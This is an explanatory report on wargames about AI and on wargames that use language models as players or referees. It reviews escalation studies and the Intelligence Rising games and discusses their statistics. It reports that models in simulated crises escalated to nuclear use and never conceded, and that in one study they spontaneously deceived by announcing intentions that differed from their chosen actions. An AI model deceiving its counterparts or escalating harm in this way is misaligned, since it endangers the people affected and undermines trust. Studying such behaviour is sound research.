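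Large language models, AI systems that produce text in response to written instructions called prompts, could do some of this work. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, software for games in which players describe their moves in their own words. A model, a person or both can handle each stage, from preparing the scenario to analysing the finished game.

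### The jobs a model can do

A language model can play a character in a game. Smith and VanderVeen's *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* describes games the CIA developed with In-Q-Tel, the organisation behind Snow Globe, in which people played alongside or against simulated characters. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game with an AI-powered adversary. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort, and NATO has to decide whether it is a commercial project or a military encroachment. The game covers about 24 hours of the crisis in five turns, and both the people and the AI receive incomplete information.

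Other organisers use models to help prepare and run games. The US Army War College uses them to write scenarios so that students can practise planning campaigns repeatedly, according to its online journal War Room (2026). RAND has an AI tool that does part of a notetaker's job by synthesising notes. Faculty's *AI Wargame Studio* advertises two-hour workshops for executives in which a model plays a competitor, another part of the software referees in six steps, and a human facilitator runs the session.

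### One turn through an automated game

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents a game with no human players, in which eight copies of one model each govern an invented nation.

At the start of each turn, the software sends every nation a prompt with descriptions of all eight nations, the past actions that nation is allowed to know about, and recent changes in figures such as military capacity and GDP. The model playing the nation writes up to 250 words of private reasoning. It then picks up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranges from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and can send any number of messages.

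The software changes the figures by a fixed amount for each action. For example, a nation that builds up its forces gains one point of military capacity. A separate model then acts as narrator and summarises the consequences, and the summary goes into every player's next prompt. The game ends after 14 turns, each representing a day.

Fixed rules change the figures, so outsiders can check that part of the adjudication. Contrary Research gives the model more power in a game based on *AI 2027*. Five teams of people submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master resolves them together, narrates the results and creates new crises. The organisers say that outcomes depend on strategy and negotiation, with no dice or luck.

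That claim doesn't account for randomness in the referee. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model refereeing the same decisions twice could produce different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which rewording a crisis-simulation prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered the models' decisions. A model acting as referee probably has the same weakness.

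An organiser can at least measure this inconsistency by submitting the same moves to the referee many times. That is nearly impossible with a human facilitator, who will remember the first ruling. Suppose an American team tries to nationalise a company, and the organiser runs the same moves 50 times. If the attempt succeeds 45 times, the ruling is fairly stable, though it could still be wrong about American politics. If it succeeds 25 times, the rest of the story depends largely on chance.

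Moves in an open game can be complicated. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of The Great Panic, a game about a zombie outbreak. One American move combined a $3 trillion stimulus package, conditions for state governments and a presidential podcast interview. A model can rule on such a move quickly, but it may favour a detailed, fluent move over a better one written plainly. The organiser could check for this by submitting the same plan in two styles.

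### The planned online version of the AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project wants to use models to reach people who will never take part in one of its exercises in person. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a request for a developer that appeared before September 2025, set a goal of eventually getting millions of people to play. At 11 players per run, reaching one million people in person would take about 91,000 runs. Models could control the other characters in the online game, so it wouldn't need a facilitator.

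The project team expected the online version to look and feel very different but to convey similar content. No public release or published test was known as of early October 2026, so nobody outside the project could yet judge whether the content was similar.

One reader advised the project to design for several players from the start, so that people and models could play together in any combination. Researchers could then replace the person playing China with a model, leave everyone else in place, and see what changed.

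*Rehearsing the Future* presents a smaller prototype, a free exercise for a single player. The paper questions whether a game with one player can capture what happens between people, and whether it is responsible to let AI do the scoring.

### When experts and models faced the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in total, with three language models that are now old. The teams advised the American President in a fictional crisis in which many small Chinese militia vessels confront a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. On the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, they responded after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. As in RAND's exercises, their first decision didn't affect what happened next.

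The models played separately from the people. For each game, one model wrote the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then stated the team's choices. Each version of the set-up had 80 simulated games.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
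| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The models' choices were fairly close to the experts'. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as for the experts, China's posture made a significant difference, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not.

However, "about as often" means only that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. If half of the 48 expert teams chose an action, the rate in 80 simulated games would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to count as significant. A model could match the experts by this standard and still behave quite differently. The more capable models also matched the experts on fewer actions, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily make models better stand-ins for people.

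All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more aggressive. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. The President ordered teams to protect American lives and the ships, and to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with these orders than without them.

The simulated discussions were worse than the decisions. Team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to disagree, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. The assigned roles therefore hardly mattered, which is a serious problem for a role-playing game.

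How the model produced the discussion mattered more than who was in it. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, and to more actions in total than the experts chose. Lamparth and colleagues expected newer models to produce better discussions, and thought using a separate model for each player might help.

### What models do when they play each other

Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three opening situations, running each combination ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, so 30 de-escalating actions offset one strike. In the neutral opening, where no nation had attacked another, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Military capacity increased in every combination.

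GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but no people played this game. The available actions and conflicting national goals might have pushed people towards escalation too.

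Newer models also escalated readily. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

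Payne finds the models' refusal to concede alarming, and it would be in a real adviser to a president. But every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, so conceding may have been a poor strategy. Having people play the same game could have shown whether they would also refuse to concede.

Other results depended more clearly on the rules. The game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Models reached full-scale nuclear war three times, and two of those were such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser but still extreme nuclear option. The game also asked for an announcement separate from the action, which practically invites players to consider bluffing, yet Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous.

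Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it was so unpredictable. But the briefing had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini made some of the remarks he quotes while playing that leader. This suggests that newer models at least take up an assigned character in their reasoning, which is encouraging for role-play. The games don't show whether a different character would have led to different moves.

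Deadlines appeared to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in those eight games by chance only 3% of the time. Payne acknowledges, however, that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change.

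Amateurs have also tried models in a game about an AI race. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* reports on three-turn games with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A sudden breakthrough in AI safety led to more openness, while a nationalisation encouraged players to concentrate resources. Players cooperated more when they communicated more. The organisers say that three turns are too few for claims about the long term, but such games can still suggest conditions for people to try.

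### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand observations

Running an automated game a thousand times shows very precisely what one model does with one prompt. The runs provide far less evidence than their number suggests about how governments, or even models in general, would behave. They all share the same training, wording and referee, so a mistaken assumption in any of these affects every run.

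Rivera and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an average escalation score of 20.9 in the neutral opening, with a margin of error of 2.9 after ten runs. A thousand runs would shrink the margin to about 0.3. But Claude 2 scored 4.8 in the same opening, and running GPT-3.5 more times would not reveal that 16-point gap.

Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from what the runs have in common. Then *n* runs contain as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent ones, according to a statistical formula. If *ρ* is 0.1, a thousand runs are worth about ten independent ones, and a million wouldn't be worth more than ten. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 suggests that the real share can be much higher.

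Each run also has less variety than it seems to. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, the eight nations had different histories and goals but used the same model, so an arms race could reflect one tendency of that model appearing in all eight. When Payne's models played against themselves, Claude's game ended on turn 7 and GPT-5.2's lasted 40 turns. RAND's groups may have shared assumptions, but they at least consisted of different people.

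An organiser can get more from the same thousand runs by spreading them across five models and 20 versions of the prompt, with ten runs for each combination. If players reject a treaty in nearly all combinations, the result doesn't depend on one model or one choice of words. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* uses part of this approach by repeating runs, randomising the order of answers, and adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. It's also worth changing the language the models reason in. The benchmark's paper cites Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

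Different models can still share the same bias. Another evaluation that the paper cites, based on United Nations Security Council records, found that models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. Five models with that bias could all misjudge a Russian move in the same way. Many models were probably also trained on *AI 2027*, so they may repeat its moves, as human players who know the story can.

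Only a comparison with people can reveal errors that all the models share. The organiser would give human groups the same briefing, roles and options, then compare the results for each decision separately. If nine of 12 human groups accept a treaty that models accept in 30% of their runs, the models are poor substitutes for people on that question, however well they match on others. Lamparth and colleagues found that models and people agreed on some actions and differed clearly on the rest. Payne thinks AI simulation is useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate it against what they know about human reasoning.

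### What automation gains and loses

Automation is most convincing as a way to find gaps, because a single run can expose one. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes a tool called grim, which its developers hope will let organisations explore many more catastrophes than they could with people alone. If one simulated run in a thousand reveals a loophole in a treaty, the scenario's author can read that run and judge whether the loophole is real, even though the runs weren't independent. An author could use models this way to correct the obvious mistakes in a draft and save the experts' time for the rest.

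Models can't replace what experts know about their own organisations. A former official may know that two agencies don't share a secure telephone line, or that a minister would never sign a certain order. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, so a model can't have learned it from text. A model may still produce a plausible but wrong account of how the agencies would cooperate, and a reader without inside knowledge won't notice the mistake.

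The arguments between players would also be hard to replace. The main dispute in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise was over the advantage of reaching AGI first. An automated committee as agreeable as the ones Lamparth and colleagues observed might have settled it without revealing that the question was open. Using a separate model for each seat could produce more disagreement, but an organiser would need to compare it with arguments between real officials to know whether it was realistic.

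A game run entirely by language models doesn't train anyone, because people can only read about the mistakes rather than make them. War Room quotes a journalist who watched a wargame at the Army War College in 1914 and wrote that the officers played "to profit by the very mistakes made".

For training, it therefore makes more sense to have models play the other characters and leave the decisions to a person. A four-hour game for 12 people takes 48 hours of their time. If models played 11 of the roles, one official could play the same game in four hours and repeat it the next week with a different strategy. That official would get far more practice, but wouldn't meet the 11 people they might have to work with in a real crisis.

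## What repeated games show about planning under uncertainty

Human players have also repeated one game many times, though far more slowly than software can. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns in 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. With that many games, a planner can hope to see which problems recur regardless of who is playing.

The study is not a statistical analysis, however. It collects what three people learned from running the games.

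### How three facilitators reached their findings

Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. They ran 33 games alone and shared the other ten. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. Facilitators filled in the form for only 17 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of all games.

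Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, led the discussions in which the three facilitators chose their questions and later combined their answers. He gave each facilitator the forms from the games they had run. Each then separately listed what decision makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours had recurred, and how their own views had changed. In a joint session, the three put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and agreed on labels.

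Making separate lists first was sensible because it stopped the most confident person from setting the agenda. But the three had designed the game together and exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. They also had to rely on memory for most of the 26 games without forms, the earliest of which were almost four years old, and people tend to remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than an uneventful one.

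The paper gives most frequencies in words such as "most games", "quite a few" and "a large minority". It doesn't publish the theme ratings, which would have let readers work out the numbers for at least the 17 documented games.

At least 39 games included some players with expert knowledge of AI, counting people still training to enter the field. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people worry about AI risk. The other groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, but the paper has no category for government departments. Most of what it reports about governments therefore probably comes from people who had never worked in one.

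### What kept happening

Government players usually reacted to problems after companies had created them. Some were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching radically transformative AI. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals. American teams often used the turn before an election to try to win it.

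The companies raced each other, and in most games governments joined in by funding or supporting them. The race often led to talks between the United States and China near the end of the game, but under time pressure the two countries usually failed to agree on terms. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. Even then, at least one party with substantial research capacity usually cheated.

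Theft of AI research was among the most common events. Late in a game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power and could steal that research. Players who hadn't protected their systems frequently learned of the danger only in the last turns, when years of successful work were at stake.

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying its system. Cyber power was often decisive at this stage, but players also used troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over its chip factories, mainly because of the competition for computing power. Losing those chips slowed the American companies but didn't stop AI progress.

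The blocs formed along national lines. The players representing China and its technology company behaved almost as one team. American companies usually sided with their government too, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and acted without its knowledge far more often than the Chinese company did.

Several of these patterns combined in one online game that Gruetzemacher ran. The American players spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement among all four teams to stop most research on new AI capabilities. Early versions of the agreement had no arbiter, and companies that no player controlled kept advancing. Meanwhile, China built up enough cyber power to come close to winning. The Americans agreed to overlook a breach of the agreement so that Alphabet could research cyber weapons, but Alphabet began work on AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's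 headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

### What a planner could learn from them

Early choices narrow later ones, often in ways the players didn't notice at the time. For example, American governments tended to form partnerships with AI companies instead of nationalising them, and the company often kept the final decision on deployment. By the last turn, the government could defend the company with its armed forces but couldn't order it to delay deployment. A government that wants that power should ask for it while the company still needs its money or protection. Delaying security also limits later options, because better defences can't recover research that a rival has already copied.

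Plans also fail because rivals act to stop them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games in which the leading side took safety seriously, but its rival attacked anyway because it feared permanent domination. A plan to build safe AI first is therefore incomplete until it explains why the country in second place would let that happen.

The facilitators came to favour an agreement that would let democratic and non-democratic governments both keep their autonomy after deployment, but they also saw how hard it would be to enforce. A country with far superior AI might break its promise, and a government with territorial claims, such as China's claim to Taiwan, might refuse to give them up.

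States have to set up verification before the endgame. To make such a promise credible, the facilitators think, states would need to build technical safeguards into their AI systems and let one another check them, which would require access to some of the world's most secret national security work. Players can't arrange this in the final half hour of a game, and governments would probably struggle to do it in the final months of a real race. Safety research also has to be done early, because a method that works for one system may take time to adapt to another.

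Repeated play, here 43 games, is useful mainly for showing that groups can know a treaty requires inspection and still arrange it too late. It also shows how much remains uncertain even when players act well. In games where everyone honoured an agreement to wait for safe AI, the facilitator typically still had to roll a die to decide the ending. The facilitators therefore recommend policies that would work across many possible events, and governments that can change course quickly.

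### The delay nobody chose

No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. Many players already knew about the dangers, and in almost every game at least one team championed AI safety. This makes the result more surprising, because one might expect such people to be more willing to wait than real executives.

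Yet the same paper reports that games often went better when players paused AI development before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services. The two findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. In an early pause, nobody has a finished system, and the teams can stop together and use the time for safety research. A team that delays once it has the system may be giving its rivals time to catch up.

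Suppose a team's system has a 75% chance of being safe now and a 90% chance if the team waits one turn. Suppose also that a rival, whose system has a 75% chance of being safe, deploys first during that turn with probability *q*, and that the first deployment settles the game. A team that only wants to avoid disaster should wait unless the rival is certain to deploy first, in which case waiting makes no difference. A team that only wants to win has a 75% chance if it deploys now and a 90% × (1 − *q*) chance if it waits, so it should wait only when *q* is below about 17%. If there is no next turn, waiting gives it no chance of winning.

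An early pause works better in this calculation because an agreement that everyone keeps brings *q* close to zero. The end of Gruetzemacher's online game was similar. After China gained a decisive advantage, its player chose to spend years checking the safety of comprehensive AI services before fully deploying them. This could count as a delay over safety or as ordinary development by a team with no rivals left. The paper doesn't define a delay precisely enough to decide which.

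The good results after early pauses are also hard to interpret. Groups that can agree on a pause are presumably good at cooperating and might have done well without one. The rules also favor pausing, since time spent on safety research should improve the final roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic".

### What zero cases in 43 games can prove

Let *p* be the share of games in which a team would delay deployment. If the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 games is (1 − *p*)⁴³, which falls to 5% when *p* is 6.7%. No delays in 43 independent games would therefore put the true rate below about 7% with 95% confidence.

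The same reasoning applies to a behaviour seen in every run. If it occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it in four out of four is *p*⁴, which is 5% when *p* is 47%. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise discussed who had carried out the attack, but the true rate among similar groups could be as low as 47%.

| Independent runs | Highest plausible rate if it never happens | Lowest plausible rate if it always happens |
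|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 17 | 16% | 84% |
| 43 | 7% | 93% |

Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, or about six per scenario. Even if every group in a typical scenario did the same thing, the share of similar groups that would do it could still fall anywhere in a wide range. To show that this share is at least 90%, an organiser would need 29 runs in which every group did it.

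These figures are the best case because they assume that every game reached the decision whether to deploy. Some games ended before that, for instance because a team had gained an overwhelming lead in cyber power, and those games provide no evidence about what the players would have chosen. The paper doesn't report how many games reached the decision. If 30 did, the upper limit would be about 10%, and if 20 did, it would be 14%. Several teams sometimes deployed in the same game, but their decisions don't count as separate trials because the teams were reacting to one another.

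The games also shared three facilitators. If all three made the delay sound like giving up, most teams would refuse it for the same reason. If the facilitator's wording completely determined the answer, there would be only three independent observations, and the upper limit would be 63%. If instead 10% of the variation came from things the games had in common, then by the formula for repeated runs of a language model, 43 games would give as much information as about eight independent ones, and the limit would be roughly 30%.

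The players were also similar to one another, so the 7% figure estimates only what other groups of students and AI researchers would do in the same game. Another hundred such groups would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't show how a cabinet or a company's board would act.

The facilitators also did not announce in advance that they would count delays. If 20 behaviours each had a 5% chance of occurring in any one game, each would have an 11% chance of never appearing in 43 games. On average, about two would be absent by chance, and someone looking back over the games could easily mistake one of those absences for a meaningful finding.

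Memory is less of a problem for this finding than for the others, because a team that built the most powerful technology in history and then refused to use it would be hard to forget. The claim that agreements commonly break down is weaker because only a few games included an agreement. If somebody cheated in four out of five such games, for example, the true rate of cheating could still be as low as 34%.

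### Which patterns the rules could have produced

Even a pattern that appeared in every one of a thousand games could come from the game's rules rather than the situation the game represents, so the main patterns are worth checking one at a time.

#### Slow governments

The evidence is weakest for governments falling behind companies, because the designers say they designed the game so that companies outpace governments that don't act early. They based this rule on history, including the slow regulation of cars and social media. That history may justify the rule, but games played under it can't confirm it.

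The limit of two actions per turn makes government players reactive too, since dealing with current problems leaves few actions to prepare for later ones. These players also struggled to invent good regulations, which the rules don't explain but the players' lack of government experience might.

#### Deception and theft

Players can act in secret every turn, and a large enough lead in cyber power wins the game, so it is unsurprising that they steal. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise has no rival teams, so it can't test this pattern.

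The frequency of theft in the game is therefore weak evidence about the real world. The consequences of theft are more informative. If AI research can be copied and possessing it determines who leads, one security failure can undo a treaty or a careful safety programme. People can examine both of those conditions without playing the game.

#### Racing

Games that offer no shared victory encourage racing. During Gruetzemacher's online game, one of the American players began to see that a rival's victory would be better than everyone losing, but felt obliged to keep competing to make the game fun. Afterwards, the player wished for a version in which everyone could win together.

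RAND's game Two Moonshots has no winners or losers, so it offers a rough check on Intelligence Rising. Its participants disagreed about whether to race, depending on whether they worried more about falling behind China or about the technology's safety. RAND has also modelled the race to AGI mathematically, assuming that outcomes depend on how countries weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Racing is therefore one possible response to a belief about the payoffs, and Intelligence Rising largely fixes that belief in advance.

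The check is limited because the script had already put China in the race and nobody played the Chinese government.

#### Cheating and attacks at the end

When players know which turn is last, they can break agreements near the end with little or no penalty. Suppose a player gains 3 points by breaking an agreement and then loses 1 point in every remaining turn because nobody trusts them. Breaking it with four turns still to come loses the player 1 point overall, but with two to come it gains 1, and on the last turn it gains the full 3. If everyone expects this, they have less reason to trust one another even in the middle of the game.

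The attacks by the runner-up have a similar cause. A team that is about to lose has nothing to protect, so even an attack with a small chance of success looks attractive. A real government in second place would still have a population and an economy to lose.

However, real governments may also face something like a last turn. The facilitators think that the first state to deploy radically transformative AI would gain, or appear to gain, a decisive advantage over the others. If governments believed this, they might treat a rival's deployment as their own last turn and behave much as the players did. Governments that expected other countries to catch up within a few years would have better reasons to keep their agreements, because they would still have a future to protect. The value of the endgame findings depends largely on which of these beliefs real leaders would hold.

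Late negotiations in the game fail partly because players have only half an hour, and real diplomats would have longer. The argument for early verification still holds, however often the talks failed in the game, because inspection is slow in reality too.

#### National blocs

The formation of national blocs is harder to attribute to the game's setup than most of the other patterns. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, and nobody told them to cooperate. The rules also list victories for single teams, so the players had some reason to stay apart. But the game had only two countries, so few other alliances were possible.

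This pattern probably comes from what players believe about China. Most players were from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators found that many were more comfortable playing Western roles. Players may have merged the two Chinese teams because they assume that Chinese companies do what the state wants. That assumption may be accurate, but its being common among players isn't independent evidence for it.

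Beliefs about American politics could have a similar effect. The facilitators report that agreements tended to collapse after a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. They also noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so the pattern may partly reflect how well the players understood each party.

### What different rules and facilitators would show

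Organisers could test most of these explanations by changing one rule at a time.

| Pattern | Possible cause in the rules | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react late | Companies are designed to outrun passive governments | Slow the companies down, or give governments more actions |
| Teams deceive and steal | Secret moves are always available, and cyber power can win the game | Make secrecy costly, and remove the cyber victory |
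| Companies race and nobody delays | Only single teams can win | Add a victory that all teams share |
| Parties break agreements | The facilitator privately asks whether they want to cheat | Let players cheat only if they raise it themselves |
| The runner-up attacks | Losing safely is no better than disaster | Give the runner-up a good result if the leader deploys safely and respects its autonomy |
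| Conflict breaks out at the end | Players know which turn is the last | End the game at random |

A random ending would be easy to try. If the facilitator ended the game with a 20% probability after every turn, players could expect four more turns on average, however long the game had already lasted. In the example above, a player who broke an agreement would then gain 3 points but lose an average of 4. The average game would have five turns, about as many as now, although some sessions would run late.

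The victory condition is the most important rule to vary because it bears directly on the decision to deploy. Organisers could randomly assign ten groups to play under the current rules and ten under rules that include a shared victory. Suppose no group delayed deployment under the current rules and four did under the new ones. If the rules made no difference, all four delays would occur under the new rules only about 4% of the time. At the average length of the games in the study, the experiment would take 90 hours of play, less than half as long as the original games.

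Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run similar games, and to include players from other parts of the world. Each outside facilitator should run both versions of the rules, because otherwise a difference in results could come from either the new rule or the new facilitator. Facilitators should also write a record of each game the same day, including whether the players reached a deployment decision and how the facilitator worded the choice.

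If teams delayed under the old rules when new facilitators ran the games, the original three facilitators had probably influenced the result. If teams delayed only when they could share a victory, the old scoring had probably discouraged delay. The finding would be much harder to dismiss if teams of former ministers and executives still refused to wait under both sets of rules with new facilitators.

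## What players learn and how it has been measured

A game whose rules reward racing and theft may still teach players something useful about AI policy, but it may also lead them to believe that the real world follows those rules. Organisers of AI games have published little about either effect, so most of the evidence comes from games on other subjects.

### How play might teach

A game makes people decide before they feel ready. An official with two actions and five minutes left has to neglect some problems, and finds out which ones they neglect. Someone who only reads about a crisis can agree that governments must handle several problems at once without having to choose between them, so a briefing can't easily teach officials about their own habits.

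Players also experience the constraints of somebody else's job. A regulator who plays Alphabet may discover that delaying a product for one turn lets Tencent take the lead. The regulator might still favour such delays in real life, but would expect the company to resist and would know why. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences reports on interviews with players of a megagame, a role-playing game with many teams. Taking on roles helped them understand opposing viewpoints, and one suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to reach.

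Such insights can be wrong, however. Four Western players could spend an afternoon playing the Chinese government and its leading company, confirm one another's assumptions, and leave more certain of them even though nobody from China has checked them.

Games also produce results that nobody intended, such as an attack on the team that took the most care over safety. This is a memorable way to learn that a plan has to work despite other people's plans. But dice and facilitators can cause such results too, and players who lose to a bad roll may draw the same lesson.

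Players can find out in the debrief which of these happened to them. If Alphabet's players don't know that China stole their research, they may blame their defeat on slow progress and decide that they should have spent less on safety.

### Enjoyment, belief, skill and work

Suppose a ministry sends ten officials to play an AI game. If they rate the day nine out of ten afterwards, that measures how much they enjoyed it. If their average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 10% to 20%, the game may have changed what they believe. If they can now notice that a draft treaty has no inspections, they have gained knowledge or a skill. If the ministry's crisis plan is better six months later because of something they did, their performance at work has improved.

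Any of these outcomes can happen without the others. The officials may enjoy the game and learn nothing, or learn to read a treaty properly without changing their estimate of the risk. A changed belief isn't necessarily learning, since people can move from an accurate belief to an inaccurate one. Each outcome needs its own measurement. A feedback form is enough for enjoyment, but measuring a skill requires a test, and measuring performance requires looking at the ministry's plans.

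### What is known about players of AI games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the game can greatly change players' beliefs, an effect the researchers hadn't expected when they started. In their account, playing makes it normal to talk about transformative AI in professional settings, where the subject might otherwise seem too speculative. Players arrive fairly confident about how AI will develop and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. Many become humbler about planning, and they gain empathy for the people whose roles they play. They also take cybersecurity and computing power more seriously.

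The paper describes all of this as facilitators' impressions, based on talking to players during and immediately after games. Such impressions overrepresent the players who talk most. Players are also excited and speaking to their host at that point, and nobody knows how many felt the same a month later. Clients paid for 22 of the games, and the facilitators received a fixed fee for paid games, although they often waived it.

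Gruetzemacher and colleagues said in 2025 that a separate study was under way to assess the game's influence on players more rigorously, using surveys and interviews. A limited search in October 2026 found neither that study nor a before-and-after survey of players in any other AI exercise. The remaining evidence is a few personal accounts, such as Steven Adler's description of how a crisis simulation changed his thinking.

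The paper reports that players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first couple of turns, and about catastrophic risks later. The designers see this as a sign that the game expands players' perspectives. But the technology in the game had also become far more dangerous by then, so the shift doesn't measure learning. A player who worries about a superhuman system on turn five is responding to the situation in the game, and may hold the same beliefs as before playing.

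The facilitators' views also changed over years of running the game. They became much more concerned that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict, and more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. These three people have had the most exposure to Intelligence Rising, so the game may well change beliefs. However, they also wrote the rules that made the attacks and lost races likely, and they were following real events over the same years.

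People can also change their minds after events that don't involve a game, so a before-and-after survey alone can't show that playing a game did anything a public event couldn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on one such event at Harvard. Among 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

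The Harvard figures also show that the apparent size of the change depends on the statistic used. Participants chose among bands 20 percentage points wide, and the median answer moved up one band, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%. The average rose by 6.4 points, so reporting only the median would make the change look about three times as large.

### Controlled studies from other fields

Evidence on learning from games is generally favourable. *Testing the Power of Game Lessons* (Martey, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) summarises Traci Sitzmann's 2011 meta-analysis of 65 studies of simulation games. Learners who played did better than those taught in other ways on factual knowledge, practical knowledge, retention and confidence in their own ability. Two later meta-analyses, of 39 and 69 studies, also favoured games overall.

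An average over so many games includes a lot of failures. Martey and colleagues cite a review in which only three of nine games improved learning. In another study they cite, students learned least from a mystery game with a rich story and most from a PowerPoint version of the same material. A further study found that a video game taught empathy and perspective-taking no better than other methods. This last result matters here because the designers of Intelligence Rising report empathy as one of its benefits.

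#### A game against cognitive bias

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for several games under its Sirius programme, which aimed to reduce people's errors of judgement. Martey and colleagues tested one in which players steer a character through nine rooms of puzzles. The game teaches players to resist three biases: explaining people's behaviour by their personality instead of their situation, looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks, and noticing bias in others but not in oneself.

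The researchers randomly assigned 480 students at three American universities to play one of four versions of the game or watch a professionally made training video. The game took 36 minutes on average and the video took 30. Everyone then answered questions outside the game, such as whether intelligence was the best explanation for a student getting an A in a hard course.

The games reduced all three biases. They did better than the video on two of the biases immediately afterward, but eight weeks later they did better on only one. Only 184 students took the later test, and those who had forgotten what they learned may have been less likely to take it.

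Two of the four versions had a full plot, in which the player infiltrates a training centre run by a sinister doctor, and the other two had almost none. The plot made no overall difference to learning. This suggests that dramatic crises and fictional news reports in an AI game may entertain people without teaching them more. Story may still be useful in such a game, because the players' decisions make up the story.

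#### A game about sharing a resource

In *Playing a Social Dilemma Game as an Exploratory Learning Activity Before Instruction*, Bush, DeCaro and DeCaro (2023) used a board game whose subject is closer to an AI race. Four players run neighbouring cattle farms. Each earns more by replacing forest with cattle, but if the players together clear 33 of the 48 forest spaces and nobody puts one back, they all lose everything. The players earned real money.

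The 186 participants, all undergraduates, were in three groups. One group played the game, watched a ten-minute lesson about social dilemmas and played again. Another watched the lesson first and then played twice. The third watched the lesson and read a magazine article about farmers draining an aquifer. All three groups then wrote short essays and answered multiple-choice questions on the same day.

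| Group | Interest (out of 7) | Social concepts in essays (out of 4) | Essays with a link to a real dilemma (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, lesson, game | 5.71 | 3.27 | 0.86 |
| Lesson, game, game | 5.93 | 2.53 | 0.52 |
| Lesson and article | 4.85 | 2.49 | 0.53 |

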